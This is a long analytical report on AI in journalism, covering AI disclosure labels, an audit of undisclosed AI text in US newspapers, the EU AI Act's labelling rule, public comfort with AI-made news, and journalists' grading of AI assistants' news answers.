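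*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of AI search answers and news reading, found that time on search pages rose by 58.3% and time on articles by 6.4%. Readers seem to have spent time on the AI answers without giving up the articles.

The objection is stronger when a news organisation publishes the AI text. Simon reports that 20% of respondents across the nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. A reader who relies on such a summary at the top of a newspaper article is accepting a few lines of AI writing from a news brand. But the 20% includes people who skipped the summary and read the article.

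## What AI labels tell readers and how readers respond

In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents remembered seeing an AI label in the past week. An AI label is a notice that AI made some or all of the content. Most readers want such labels, but experiments suggest that some labels make people trust an article less, which gives publishers a reason not to disclose AI use. Among 200 American newspaper articles that a detector had flagged for AI use, researchers found only 7 that disclosed it.

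### How many people see labels

The 24% figure is an average across all nine countries. Simon reports that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news story in the same week, and according to fg-zettelkasten, 49% had come across at least one AI feature on a news site or app.

In 2025 the researchers asked how often people see labels or disclaimers about the use of generative AI in a news story. Daily was the answer for 19% and weekly for a further 9%, which together make up the 28% weekly figure in the 2025 report's summary. Another 10% saw labels monthly, a third never saw them and 28% did not know. Since 77% of respondents used news daily, at most a quarter of daily news users (19 / 77) saw a label every day.

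The apparent fall from 28% in 2025 to 24% in 2026 does not show that labels have become rarer. The 2025 question was about people's usual habits, while the 2026 figure refers to one particular week. The earlier question also specified a news story, whereas Simon describes the labels in the 2026 result as being on "content". And the countries differ. If 28% of people in the six core countries still saw labels at least weekly, and only 16% did in Australia, Finland and Norway, the average would be

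(6 × 28 + 3 × 16) / 9 = 24%.

The 16% is invented but realistic, because labels were much rarer in some core countries than in others. Simon and colleagues published these national figures for 2025:

| Country | See AI labels daily | Saw no AI feature on a news site or app in the past week | Often or always suspect unlabelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 33% | 50% | 12% |
| Argentina | 32% | 44% | 30% |
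| US | 16% | 55% | 17% |
| France | 16% | 62% | 12% |
| Denmark | 12% | 73% | 8% |
| UK | 6% | 76% | 8% |

The figures on AI features are somewhat easier to compare across years. The 2025 question also covered the past week and included features that people had seen but not used. Of the four features listed, 19% of people had seen bullet-point summaries, 16% chatbots that answer questions about the news, 14% audio versions of articles and 11% video versions. Because 60% had seen none of these, about 40% had seen at least one, compared with 49% in 2026.

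The new countries probably don't explain the whole increase. If nothing had changed in the core countries, the new ones would have had to average 67%, well above the 56% in Argentina, the highest share in 2025. The share who had seen a bullet-point summary rose only from 19% to 20%, so the growth must come from other features. If the researchers added features to the 2026 list, that could explain more of the increase, because the total could rise without any news site changing.

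### What the 24% can't show

The share of people who remember seeing a label depends on how often publishers label content, how often readers notice the labels, and whether they still remember them when surveyed, so that figure alone can't show how much each factor contributes.

Suppose that everyone reads 20 articles a week, that publishers label a share *f* of them, and that a reader notices and remembers any given label with probability *n*. The chance of remembering at least one label is then

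1 − (1 − *fn*)²⁰,

which equals 24% when *fn* is about 0.014. Publishers might label 1.4% of articles and readers remember every label. Or publishers might label 14% and readers remember one in ten. A newspaper that wants to know whether its labels work would need to know which is closer to the truth, because in one case it should label more and in the other it should make its labels easier to see.

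Readers may miss many labels. Cleveland.com, for example, puts its notice at the bottom of the article, and Simon and colleagues warn that labels can be hard to spot.

People can also misremember a label they saw elsewhere as one on a news article. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube each mark AI content in their own way. Someone who saw such a mark on a holiday video may well answer yes to a question about labels in a news survey.

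### AI use that readers don't hear about

The best evidence on unlabelled AI comes from the United States. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI-detection program, estimated whether each article was human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, and classified 57% of those as AI-generated and 43% as mixed.

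#### How far to trust the detector

Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, so independent checks matter. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles, while outside researchers found an error rate of 0.08%. The audit also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged 5 of them, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 190 of the 186,507 articles, about 1% of the roughly 17,000 it did flag, so false alarms can't explain the result.

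The amount of AI text the detector misses is less certain. The researchers ran 1,000 of the articles through a rival detector, GPTZero. It agreed with Pangram on 98% of the articles Pangram classified as human-written, but on only 78% of those it classified as AI-generated. The researchers think the two programs differ mainly in how they treat mixed texts.

"Mixed" is also a broad category. Pangram can detect that some passages look AI-written and others don't, but it can't distinguish a paragraph that a reporter asked AI to polish, which readers might not mind, from one that AI wrote from scratch.

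#### Where AI text appears

Pangram flagged AI text in 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. The share was highest for weather (28%) and lowest for war and conflict (4%), which roughly matches readers' preference for AI in less serious subjects. Articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, had a share of 31%. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, was one of the heavier users, with AI text in 81% of its weather articles.

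Opinion pages don't fit this pattern, because readers are especially uncomfortable with AI in commentary. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The papers' own columnists hardly use AI, but politicians, executives and scientists who write as guests often do. Editors may not know when guests have used AI, in which case they can't label it. The researchers found the same problem in a human reporter's article, which contained an AI-written quotation that a source had probably supplied.

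#### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure of AI use. Seven of the articles, or 3.5%, had one. With a sample of this size, the true share is probably between about 2% and 7%.

The paper also states that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use, but that figure seems to describe their policies. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed AI under certain conditions, and 2 banned it. A newspaper can have a policy and still not label a particular article, and this may be true of most of the 12.

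If 9.1% of articles contain AI text and 3.5% of those disclose it, about 3 in 1,000 articles carry a disclosure. A person who reads 20 newspaper articles a day would have a 6% chance of seeing one each day. Yet 16% of Americans told the Reuters Institute that they see AI labels daily. Some probably see them on television or social media, and others misremember. The 3.5% may also be too low for articles as a whole, because it is based on one article per newspaper. That gives little weight to chains that disclose AI use in a whole category of articles, as Advance does for weather reports.

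Undisclosed AI use matters more because the AI-generated articles were less accurate than the others. The researchers checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand and found at least one invented or wrong claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles, compared with 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were made-up quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Readers of the AI-generated articles therefore had a good reason to want a warning, though this doesn't prove that AI caused the whole difference, since the newspapers that use AI most may also have the fewest editors.

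#### Readers' suspicions

In 2025, 15% of respondents said they often or always suspect that unlabelled news stories were made with the help of AI. Simon and colleagues call this a fringe view and consider it good news for publishers, but they add that most people think they come across unlabelled AI at least sometimes.

Only 17% of US respondents often or always had this suspicion, but the audit makes that result look less reassuring. At the rates it found, regular newspaper readers in the US come across AI text almost every week, and many of them evidently don't suspect it. News organisations benefit from this for now, but their readers' trust depends partly on not knowing that they are reading AI text.

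The national figures don't show that suspicion is lower where AI labels are more common. People in Argentina and Japan see labels about equally often, but suspicion is more than twice as common in Argentina. In the UK, both labels and suspicion are rare.

### How readers react to a label

In Pew Research Center surveys that the newspaper audit cites, 76% of Americans said it was important to know whether AI generated the text they are reading, and 56% said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it. So many people must want information that would lower their confidence in an article.

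Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how people react to headlines labelled "AI-generated". *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to people taking "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything and nobody supervised it.

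A reporter who spends two days on a story, has AI tidy the draft and checks every line may get the same label as a website that nobody edits. Readers who assume the label means full automation will judge both the same way, which is a serious problem for newsrooms.

In a study of whole articles, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that readers trusted AI-generated articles less when they carried a label, although they still rated them as accurate and fair. The survey similarly found that people expect AI to make news less trustworthy but hardly less accurate. In Toff and Simon's study, listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust, which suggests that readers were partly worried about where the information came from.

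In another experiment that Prajod and colleagues describe, people found news with an AI label less credible whether or not it was political, but they were less willing to share it only when it was political.

#### Short and detailed labels

A short label leaves much unexplained. In a laboratory study with 40 people, Prajod and colleagues tested whether a longer one that describes the human checks helps. They used ChatGPT to rewrite political and lifestyle articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, either changing very little or generating most of the text. Participants read the articles with no label, a one-line label or a detailed one.

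For the heavily rewritten articles, the one-line label was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed label listed the AI's tasks, including the first draft and the "factual synthesis", stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

| Compared with no label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article and outlet | About the same | Lower |
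| Willingness to subscribe | About the same | Lower |
| Checking the source | More often | Most often |

Trust fell when participants saw the detailed label, even though it mentioned human review. About two-thirds still preferred it because it was more open, and most of those who preferred a one-line label wanted a way to get more detail.

Participants may have reacted to how much AI they thought was involved, and not only to the length of the label. For the lightly edited articles, the one-line label mentioned only an extra layer in the editing process, while the detailed label also mentioned structuring the content and suggesting fact checks. The detailed label makes AI seem to have done more, although the article was the same. If participants reacted to that difference, a detailed label for a minor use could do less harm by describing only that use.

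The one-line result also needs caution, because with 40 participants a modest loss of trust could easily go unnoticed. In the much larger experiment by Zoizner and colleagues, naming AI as the author made people less likely to choose a post. Everyone in the laboratory study also began with unlabelled articles, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison between labelled and unlabelled articles. The researchers put the labels at the top and told participants to read them, but newspapers can't make their readers read a label.

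More source checking can be a good sign, since critics of AI would advise readers to check the source of an AI-drafted article. Participants could spend a token to see which news organisation an article was based on, and the researchers treated this as a sign of lower trust. But in interviews, people said they checked mainly because the subject interested them.

### The disclosure dilemma

Researchers call the conflict between openness and trust the transparency dilemma, or disclosure dilemma. Competition between publishers is part of the problem.

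Suppose two newspapers each use AI to draft a report on the same council meeting, and each has an editor check it carefully. A hundred people will each read one of the two reports. If neither newspaper labels its report as made with AI, each gets 50 readers. If only one does, it gets 45 and its competitor gets 55. If both do, each gets 50, provided that nobody stops reading both. Whatever its competitor does, a newspaper gets 5 more readers by not labeling its report. Both therefore have a reason not to label, even though most of the hundred readers want to know whether AI was used.

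Staying silent is the newspapers' best choice only while nobody finds out. Suppose a newspaper loses 40 readers if someone exposes its hidden AI use. Silence then loses more readers on average than it saves once the chance of exposure is above 5 / 40, or 12.5%. Detectors such as Pangram raise that chance, because a competitor or an annoyed reader can now test an article in seconds. The newspaper audit also has a public dashboard of results, which the researchers have promised to update. Staff can also speak up, as the Cleveland.com reporter did about her byline.

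Lower trust may not be a bad result. If AI-generated articles contain more errors, readers should trust them less, and a label that makes them do so is working. This argument supports labels on unchecked AI text, but it only weakly supports the plain "AI-generated" label. Altay and Gilardi found that this label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, making readers more doubtful without helping them tell the two apart.

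### Labels that readers might prefer

The most common answer to the dilemma is to describe what people did as well as what AI did, so that readers don't assume full automation. The experiment with detailed labels shows that a sentence about human review is not enough, which fits survey respondents' doubts about human checking. Listing sources may work better because readers can look at them.

Kusters and colleagues tried showing how people and AI divided the work on an article instead of describing it. Ten designers and design researchers came up with 69 ideas, which the team turned into four prototypes: a text, a timeline organised by who did the work, a timeline organised by task, and a chatbot that answers questions about how the article was produced. In a laboratory, 32 people used all four with articles produced mostly by people or mostly by AI.

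Text was the least effective way to explain how people and AI had worked together on an article. The timelines gave a clearer overview of the editorial steps, and the chatbot gave the most detailed information. But both timelines could mislead. The timeline organised by who did the work made AI's part seem larger in articles that people had mostly written, and the one organised by task made the human part seem larger in articles that AI had mostly written. A publisher could therefore make its AI use look smaller through its choice of timeline, without saying anything false.

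A publisher can also show the details only when a reader asks for them. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod (2026) argues from an experiment with 34 news readers that the two usual kinds of label, long disclosures and single lines, both fail. Readers scroll past long disclosures, which then give only an illusion of openness. From a single line, readers learn that AI was involved but not how, so they put effort into searching the text for signs of it. Participants suggested a short label that expands to show more, a chart of how much AI contributed, information about the outlet as a whole, and labels for articles that involved no AI.

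Information about an outlet's overall use of AI suits routine tasks such as spelling corrections, where a notice on every article would soon become meaningless. Research that Prajod and colleagues cite found that audiences tend to prefer a general policy statement for such tasks and rely on the outlet's reputation for the rest. In the audit, 186 of the 200 American newspapers had no published AI policy, so they could start by publishing one.

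A "no AI" label would give the newspaper in the example that used no AI something to advertise, without requiring others to admit that they used it. The NewsGuild's campaign for human journalism is a step toward this kind of labeling. But it would be hard to ensure that the label was accurate. A publisher would have to vouch for every guest column and emailed quotation, and readers couldn't check the claim without a detector. Publishers would also need to define "no AI", since a strict definition would exclude a reporter who uses AI to transcribe an interview.

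### What European law requires

If every publisher had to label AI text, no newspaper would lose readers to a competitor that left its AI text unlabelled. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires labels for only a small part of the news.

The rule covers text generated or manipulated by AI and published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation that uses the AI system must disclose its use, so if a newspaper publishes an article written with ChatGPT, the newspaper, not OpenAI, is responsible for the label.

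Under a wide exception, the publisher needs no label if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has gone through human review or editorial control. Most newspapers already take editorial responsibility for what they publish, so whether they need a label usually depends on whether anyone reviewed the text.

Suppose a company in Denmark runs a local news site. Every night, its software downloads the minutes of council meetings, has a language model turn them into articles, and publishes the articles before anyone has read them. Because the articles inform the public about local government and nobody reviewed them, the company has to disclose that AI wrote them, even if it accepts full responsibility for the site.

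Suppose a reporter at a Danish newspaper attends the same council meeting and sends her notes to an editor. The editor has AI write the article, compares each claim with the notes, corrects two figures and publishes it, with the newspaper taking responsibility for it. The newspaper doesn't have to label the article, although AI wrote nearly every sentence. An AI rewrite desk like Cleveland.com's could operate in the EU without labels as long as its editors really reviewed the drafts. Il Foglio probably wouldn't have needed its AI notices either, since Cerasa read the articles and asked for new versions.

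Prajod and colleagues are right that the Act leaves most disclosure in journalism to self-regulation. They attribute this to the Act's definitions, which they say typically do not cover editorial work. For text, the exception in Article 50(4) is a more important reason. Article 50(4) can apply to newspapers, but those that edit their articles will seldom have to add a label.

Human review is decisive under the law, but survey respondents were only slightly more comfortable with AI-made news when a person oversaw it. Kusters and colleagues note that readers want to know about AI use even when a person has reviewed the text. The law does not specify how thorough the review must be, so publishers may disagree about whether a quick look at the headline and first paragraph is enough.

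Article 50(4) has a stricter rule for deepfakes, meaning AI-made or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The exception for human review does not apply to them, so a newspaper that illustrates a flood with a realistic AI picture of the town has to disclose it even if editors approved the picture. This rule is closer to public opinion, since realistic images were among the uses of AI that people accepted least in 2025.

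The survey can provide little evidence about the law's impact. Fieldwork began on 14 August, only 12 days after the rule took effect, and three of the nine countries (Denmark, Finland and France) are in the EU.

The exception could even make the dilemma worse. If publishers in the EU label only the AI text they must label, readers may learn that an AI label means nobody checked the article. A newspaper that carefully reviews its AI drafts and labels them anyway would then look as if it had skipped the review.

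## Where the discomfort comes from and whether it is fading

Audiences have shown little sign so far of becoming more accepting of AI-made news, though Simon expects them to and editors such as Quinn depend on it. Only 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI in 2026, the same as in 2025, although weekly AI use had risen from 18% in 2024 to 51%. People who know more about AI seem to be more wary of it. Public opinion also depends on who is using AI, with people hopeful about its use in science and health care but pessimistic about its use in the news media.

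### What the flat line rules out

People often distrust a new technology until they have used it, so one might expect acceptance of AI-made news to grow with AI use. Suppose that 30% of weekly AI users are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 5% of everyone else, and that new users soon think like existing ones. (These numbers are invented.) When 34% of people use AI weekly, as in 2025, the average is

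0.34 × 30 + 0.66 × 5 = 13.5%.

When 51% do, as in 2026, it is

0.51 × 30 + 0.49 × 5 ≈ 18%.

The researchers would have noticed a 4-point rise, which is twice their threshold for a meaningful difference. The same assumptions give 9.5% for 2024, so comfort should have risen by about 8 points in two years. Instead it fell from about 14% to 12%.

Adding the three new countries can't have masked such a rise. If the 12% is a nine-country average, it includes Norway, where 14% were comfortable. Even if nobody in Australia or Finland was comfortable, the average for the six core countries would be only (9 × 12 − 14) / 6 ≈ 16%.

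The real figures also limit how many AI users can be comfortable with news made entirely by AI. If 12% of people are comfortable and 51% use AI weekly, at most 12 / 51 of weekly users, or just under a quarter, are comfortable. The true share is probably lower, because this limit assumes that every comfortable person uses AI weekly. The limit is also approximate, because the 12% may cover more countries than the 51%. In 2024 the same calculation would have given a limit of 78%.

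We can therefore rule out that using AI quickly makes most people comfortable with AI-made news. But several other explanations fit the flat line.

One explanation is that the first people to use AI were already more comfortable with it, and that using it changes nobody's mind. In the invented example, the 17% of people who started using AI between 2025 and 2026 would still have a comfort level of 5%. Comfort among weekly users would fall from 30% to about 22%, while the overall average stayed at 13.5%. A newspaper might report that AI users were turning against AI-made news, although nobody had changed their opinion.

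Good and bad experiences with AI could also cancel out. More than one in three Norwegians say they often or very often come across AI-made content they first thought was real, according to Digi.no's *Nordmenn har stor betalingsvilje for KI-tjenester* (2026). If someone finds ChatGPT useful at work and is fooled by a fake video in the evening, both experiences make them more familiar with AI.

Or people may be becoming comfortable too slowly for three surveys to show it. If one weekly user in 40 became comfortable each year, the average share of people who are comfortable would have risen by less than 1 point between 2025 and 2026. Ten years at the 2026 level of use would add about 13 points, doubling that share.

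Generational change would be slower still. Younger people are more comfortable with AI-made news, so the share of adults who are comfortable with it could rise as they replace older people. Suppose that each year one in 70 adults dies and an 18-year-old replaces them, and that 20% of the 18-year-olds are comfortable, compared with 5% of those who die. The share would then rise by 15/70, or about 0.2 percentage points, a year, so an editor waiting for a more accepting generation may have to wait decades.

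Using a chatbot also gives people little experience of AI-made news. Norway is a somewhat better test of whether familiarity makes people comfortable, because Norwegians see a lot of AI on news sites. Aarli-Grøndalen reports that 31% had seen an AI-generated summary on a news site in the past week, the highest share of the nine countries, compared with an average of 20%. Norway also has the highest share of people with paid access to AI (26%). If familiarity made people comfortable, Norwegians should be more comfortable than most, but the share who are comfortable (14%) is within 2 points of the average. Norway is only one country, though, and it is unusual because a larger share of people pay for news there than anywhere else, so Norwegians may have better journalism to compare AI with.

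Reading AI-generated news once doesn't seem to help much either. Participants who read it in the Swiss experiment by Gilardi and colleagues were no more willing to read it in future.

### Users and people who never use AI

Nielsen describes public attitudes to AI in news as relatively settled, but average attitudes can stay the same while people disagree more. He also sees "a rather polarized pattern" in some attitudes to AI, with users far more optimistic than non-users. He adds that some non-users may not want to use it at all.

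This difference could grow even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose that 20% of people refuse to use AI on principle. They would have made up about a quarter of the 82% who did not use it weekly in 2024, and two-fifths of the 49% who did not in 2026. The average non-user would seem more hostile because people who had just not got round to trying AI would have left the group.

People who are disappointed by AI may also stop using it, and researchers then count them as non-users, which would make the remaining users look more satisfied. In the Digital News Report, users trusted news from AI chatbots far more than non-users did, but that doesn't show that non-users would come to trust it if they started using chatbots for news.

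AI users also tend to be younger, better educated and better paid, and to have more highly skilled jobs. In Norway, 80% of people aged 18 to 24 use AI weekly, compared with 57% of all adults. These traits overlap, so a separate percentage for each can't show which matters most. For example, a consultant with a degree and a high salary may use AI mainly because her employer pays for it.

People in different jobs may also be using different products. According to Abu-Fadel, Simon notes that many people use free versions, which may be less capable than paid ones. He cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who sees a widening "gap in shared understanding of LLM capability" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind ChatGPT) between people with different levels of exposure to AI. When a survey asks about news made "entirely by AI", a lawyer with a paid subscription may imagine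 something much better than a pensioner who has seen only the summaries above search results.

Simon worries about this divide for reasons beyond news. Public institutions will increasingly make decisions about AI that will affect people who never use it. If a council uses AI to handle housing applications, for example, it will affect tenants who have never opened a chatbot as well as officials who use one every day.

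In Norway, 49% of people who use AI daily had paid for digital news in the past year, compared with 35% of those who never use it. Tellef Raabe of Fritt Ord, the foundation that supported Norway's part in the survey, notes that the most intensive news users are also the most likely to use AI for news. Education and income probably explain some of this overlap, since they make people more likely both to use AI and to subscribe to a newspaper. The overlap may also help explain why growing use has not made people more comfortable, since many of the people who know AI best value journalism enough to pay for it.

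### What people know about AI

Some publishers may hope that readers will accept AI-made news once they understand the technology. The researchers tested respondents' knowledge of AI with the SAIL4ALL scale, which has 52 true-or-false statements covering five areas.

On average, respondents in the nine countries answered 74% correctly, and so did Norwegians. That sounds better than it is, because a person who tosses a coin for every statement gets about 50%. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, then

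*k* + (1 − *k*) / 2 = 0.74,

which gives *k* = 0.48. Respondents may therefore have known only about half the answers.

People who use AI a lot don't necessarily know much about it. The youngest adults in Norway use AI most but have the lowest knowledge score of any age group. Ståle Grut, who also works at Fritt Ord, says the heaviest users most often overestimate what AI can do.

#### Equally aware, slightly less trusting

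Among people equally aware of AI, those with higher scores use and trust it slightly less, according to fg-zettelkasten. This doesn't necessarily mean that people use AI less the more they know, as the following invented figures show.

| Share who use AI weekly | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| People who have heard of few AI systems | 30% | 27% |
| People who have heard of many AI systems | 70% | 65% |

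In both rows, the people who know more use AI a little less. Suppose that 70% of the high-knowledge group have heard of many systems, but only 30% of the low-knowledge group have. Then 54% of the high-knowledge group would use AI, compared with 42% of the low-knowledge group. People who know more would use AI more overall, but less than people who know less and have heard of a similar number of systems.

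The researchers' explanation is that high scorers know more about AI's limitations. This is plausible, because someone who knows that chatbots can invent sources has a reason to be careful. But the result is a correlation, and people who already distrust AI may also read more about its failures and so score higher. Age may contribute too, since the youngest Norwegians use AI heavily and score low.

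Comparing people who have heard of the same number of AI systems can also create a misleading pattern. A person can learn the names of many systems by reading about AI or by using it a lot. Within each group, those who know little about AI probably learned the names through use. The comparison could then show more use among people who know less, even if knowledge had no effect on use.

Each person was given only some of the statements, which makes individual scores less certain. If each had answered a hypothetical 13, luck alone would typically have moved a person's score by about 12 percentage points. Some well-informed people would have scored low and some poorly informed people high, which usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The true link between knowledge and distrust may therefore be stronger than "slightly" suggests.

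#### Knowledge and discomfort with AI-made news

Digi.no's article on the Norwegian results reports that 39% of people with the highest knowledge scores were very uncomfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 20% of those with the lowest scores. A publisher would hope to see less discomfort among people with higher scores.

Part of the link between knowledge and discomfort may arise because people who know little about AI have fewer firm opinions. They may choose a neutral answer, or "somewhat uncomfortable", where a well-informed person chooses "very uncomfortable". Ruling this out requires knowing whether high scorers also choose "very comfortable" more often than low scorers. If they do, knowledge makes people more decided in both directions; otherwise, it does go together with discomfort.

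Either way, the figures give publishers little reason to think that teaching readers about AI will make them accept AI-made news. A course on how language models work would presumably cover the mistakes they make, which could make readers more wary.

### Falling hopes in Denmark

A Danish poll also suggests that people don't necessarily warm to AI as it spreads. TrygFonden, a Danish foundation, commissioned the poll of nearly 2,000 people, which Politiken's *Danskernes forventninger til ai er styrtdykket på bare to år* (2026) reported in September. The share of Danes who expected AI to benefit people like themselves, raise economic growth and improve welfare services fell from roughly half to a third in two years. Peter Madsen, a TrygFonden project manager who has worked on many opinion surveys, says that such a large change in such a short time is very rare.

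With samples of 2,000, sampling error would explain a change of only about 3 points, so the fall is real unless the poll's methods changed. It happened while weekly AI use across the core countries nearly tripled. If users are more optimistic than non-users, as Nielsen finds, growth in use alone should have raised the average. Since the Danish average fell instead, users may have lost some of their optimism, or non-users may have become much more pessimistic. Experts told Politiken that bad experiences seem to have contributed to the aversion to AI.

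Much of the decline may have come before mid-2025. In the Reuters Institute's survey that summer, 36% of Danes expected AI to make society better, close to the one-third TrygFonden found a year later, though the two questions differ.

The Danish poll was about AI in general, so it can't show whether Danes have become less comfortable with AI-made news. Denmark had a large comfort gap even when more Danes were hopeful about AI than worried, so losing that hope may not make them much less comfortable. But the poll should worry editors who expect goodwill to grow with use.

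### Distrust of AI or distrust of the news media

People may also dislike AI-made news because they distrust the organisations that would publish it. The survey gives this some support, since people were optimistic about AI in science and health care but pessimistic about it in politics, government, social media and news. Dislike of AI alone can't explain that difference. Nielsen calls it pessimism about specific sectors rather than "blanket pessimism". The results were very similar when the researchers asked what AI would mean for people's own lives instead of society.

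People don't seem to be more pessimistic about a sector simply because they think it uses AI more. They were most pessimistic about politicians, but in 2025, 40% of respondents thought politicians and political parties always or often used generative AI, which was about average for the 12 sectors in the survey.

This pattern also predates most people's experience of AI. In the 2024 survey, Fletcher and Nielsen found that less than a third of people trusted the news media, politicians or social media companies to use generative AI responsibly.

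But the sectors also use AI for different things. A person might think AI is good at finding tumours in scans and bad at judging which politician is lying. They would then be optimistic about AI in hospitals and pessimistic about it in newspapers, even if they trusted doctors and journalists equally.

#### Ability, benevolence and integrity

To find out why people hold these opinions, the researchers divided trust into three parts. Ability is whether an organisation can do something well, benevolence is whether it cares about the people it serves, and integrity is whether it is honest and keeps to its principles.

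If a newspaper starts drafting its court reports with AI, a reader who doubts the newspaper's ability worries that its editors will miss an invented quotation. A reader who doubts its benevolence thinks it will use the savings to pay its owners instead of sending a reporter to more trials. A reader who doubts its integrity expects it to put a journalist's name on an article that AI wrote.

According to fg-zettelkasten, perceived dishonesty drives the pessimism about these sectors. This helps explain why people in the 2025 results expected AI to make news much less trustworthy but hardly less accurate. If their main doubt is about honesty, they can believe the facts in an AI-drafted article and still not trust the newspaper.

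Editors also have a reason not to expect better AI to solve the problem, because a model that makes half as many mistakes improves a newspaper's ability without making the newspaper more open about when it uses AI.

"Drives" is a strong word for a survey result, though. People who dislike politicians may rate them as dishonest, incompetent and uncaring, and also expect them to misuse AI, without any of these opinions causing another. The survey can show that perceived dishonesty is the rating most closely associated with pessimism. Testing whether it causes pessimism would require an experiment that changes how honest an organisation seems, for example by telling randomly chosen readers about an independent audit of its AI use, and then checks whether their expectations improve.

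#### Record low trust in news

Trust in news has also fallen, to 37% in the 2026 Digital News Report, the lowest share since the Institute began measuring it in 2015. It fell in 29 of the 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

Many people also doubt that the news is independent. GIJN reports that in 26 countries where the Institute asked, 70% said media owners have undue influence on the news, 70% said the same of governments and politicians, and 59% said it of advertisers. A reader who already believes that owners interfere with the news could easily see AI as another way for them to do it.

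But distrust of the news media can't fully explain the discomfort either. Distrust alone would make people about equally uncomfortable with news from journalists and news from AI, because the same organisations would publish both. Yet the gap in comfort between the two was 55 points in 2026, and comfort with journalists' work had probably risen even though trust in news had reached a record low.

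People also distrust AI when no newspaper is involved. Only a fifth of people in the Digital News Report trust news from AI chatbots. Press Gazette reports a figure of 6% for the UK, which had the largest comfort gap of the six core countries in 2025. British readers seem to have doubts about AI itself, in addition to any about their newspapers.

The two explanations therefore work best together. In the comfort question, people clearly prefer journalists to AI within the same industry, and in the question about sectors, they are clearly more worried about some users of AI than others. A newspaper that uses AI faces doubts about both the technology and the newspaper itself, while a hospital faces mainly doubts about the technology.

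A newspaper's own readers may judge it less harshly than these averages suggest. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that trust in most individual news brands has held up, even as trust in news as a whole has declined. Jim Egan, the lead author of the Digital News Report, says that people largely continue to trust the news providers they know best. Since the comfort question covers news in general, a publisher could learn more by asking its subscribers the same question about its own articles. Repeating the question with the same people every year would also show whether individual readers get used to AI, which the Institute can't tell because it surveys a new sample each time.

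## Whether AI answers are accurate enough for news, and what publishers lose

In the nine-country survey, 72% of people who use AI for news trusted the answers. Researchers who checked AI answers found factual error rates from under 5% to over 40%, depending on the product, the questions and what counted as an error. Publishers, whose reporting supplies many of the answers, are getting fewer visits from search engines, partly because of AI answers.

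### How journalists graded answers in 2025

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. They asked the assistants 30 questions based on what audiences search for. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

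The journalists judged whether the facts and quotations were right, whether the sources supported the claims, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting, and whether there was enough context. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, though Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

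Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). A correct answer without a link to any source also counted as having a problem, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Among answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations.

Gemini raised the overall figure because 76% of its answers had a significant problem of some kind, mostly with sourcing, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

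Two features of the test may have skewed its results in opposite directions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU acknowledges that the request may have caused this, and few ordinary users phrase questions that way. But the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to stop AI companies from accessing their content, so the assistants had better access to reliable reporting than usual.

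These figures describe products from mid-2025, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, when it was more than a year old, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

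### Audits of newer products

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on each day's news for two weeks in February 2026. An AI model turned BBC reports in six languages into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure or a place. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69%.

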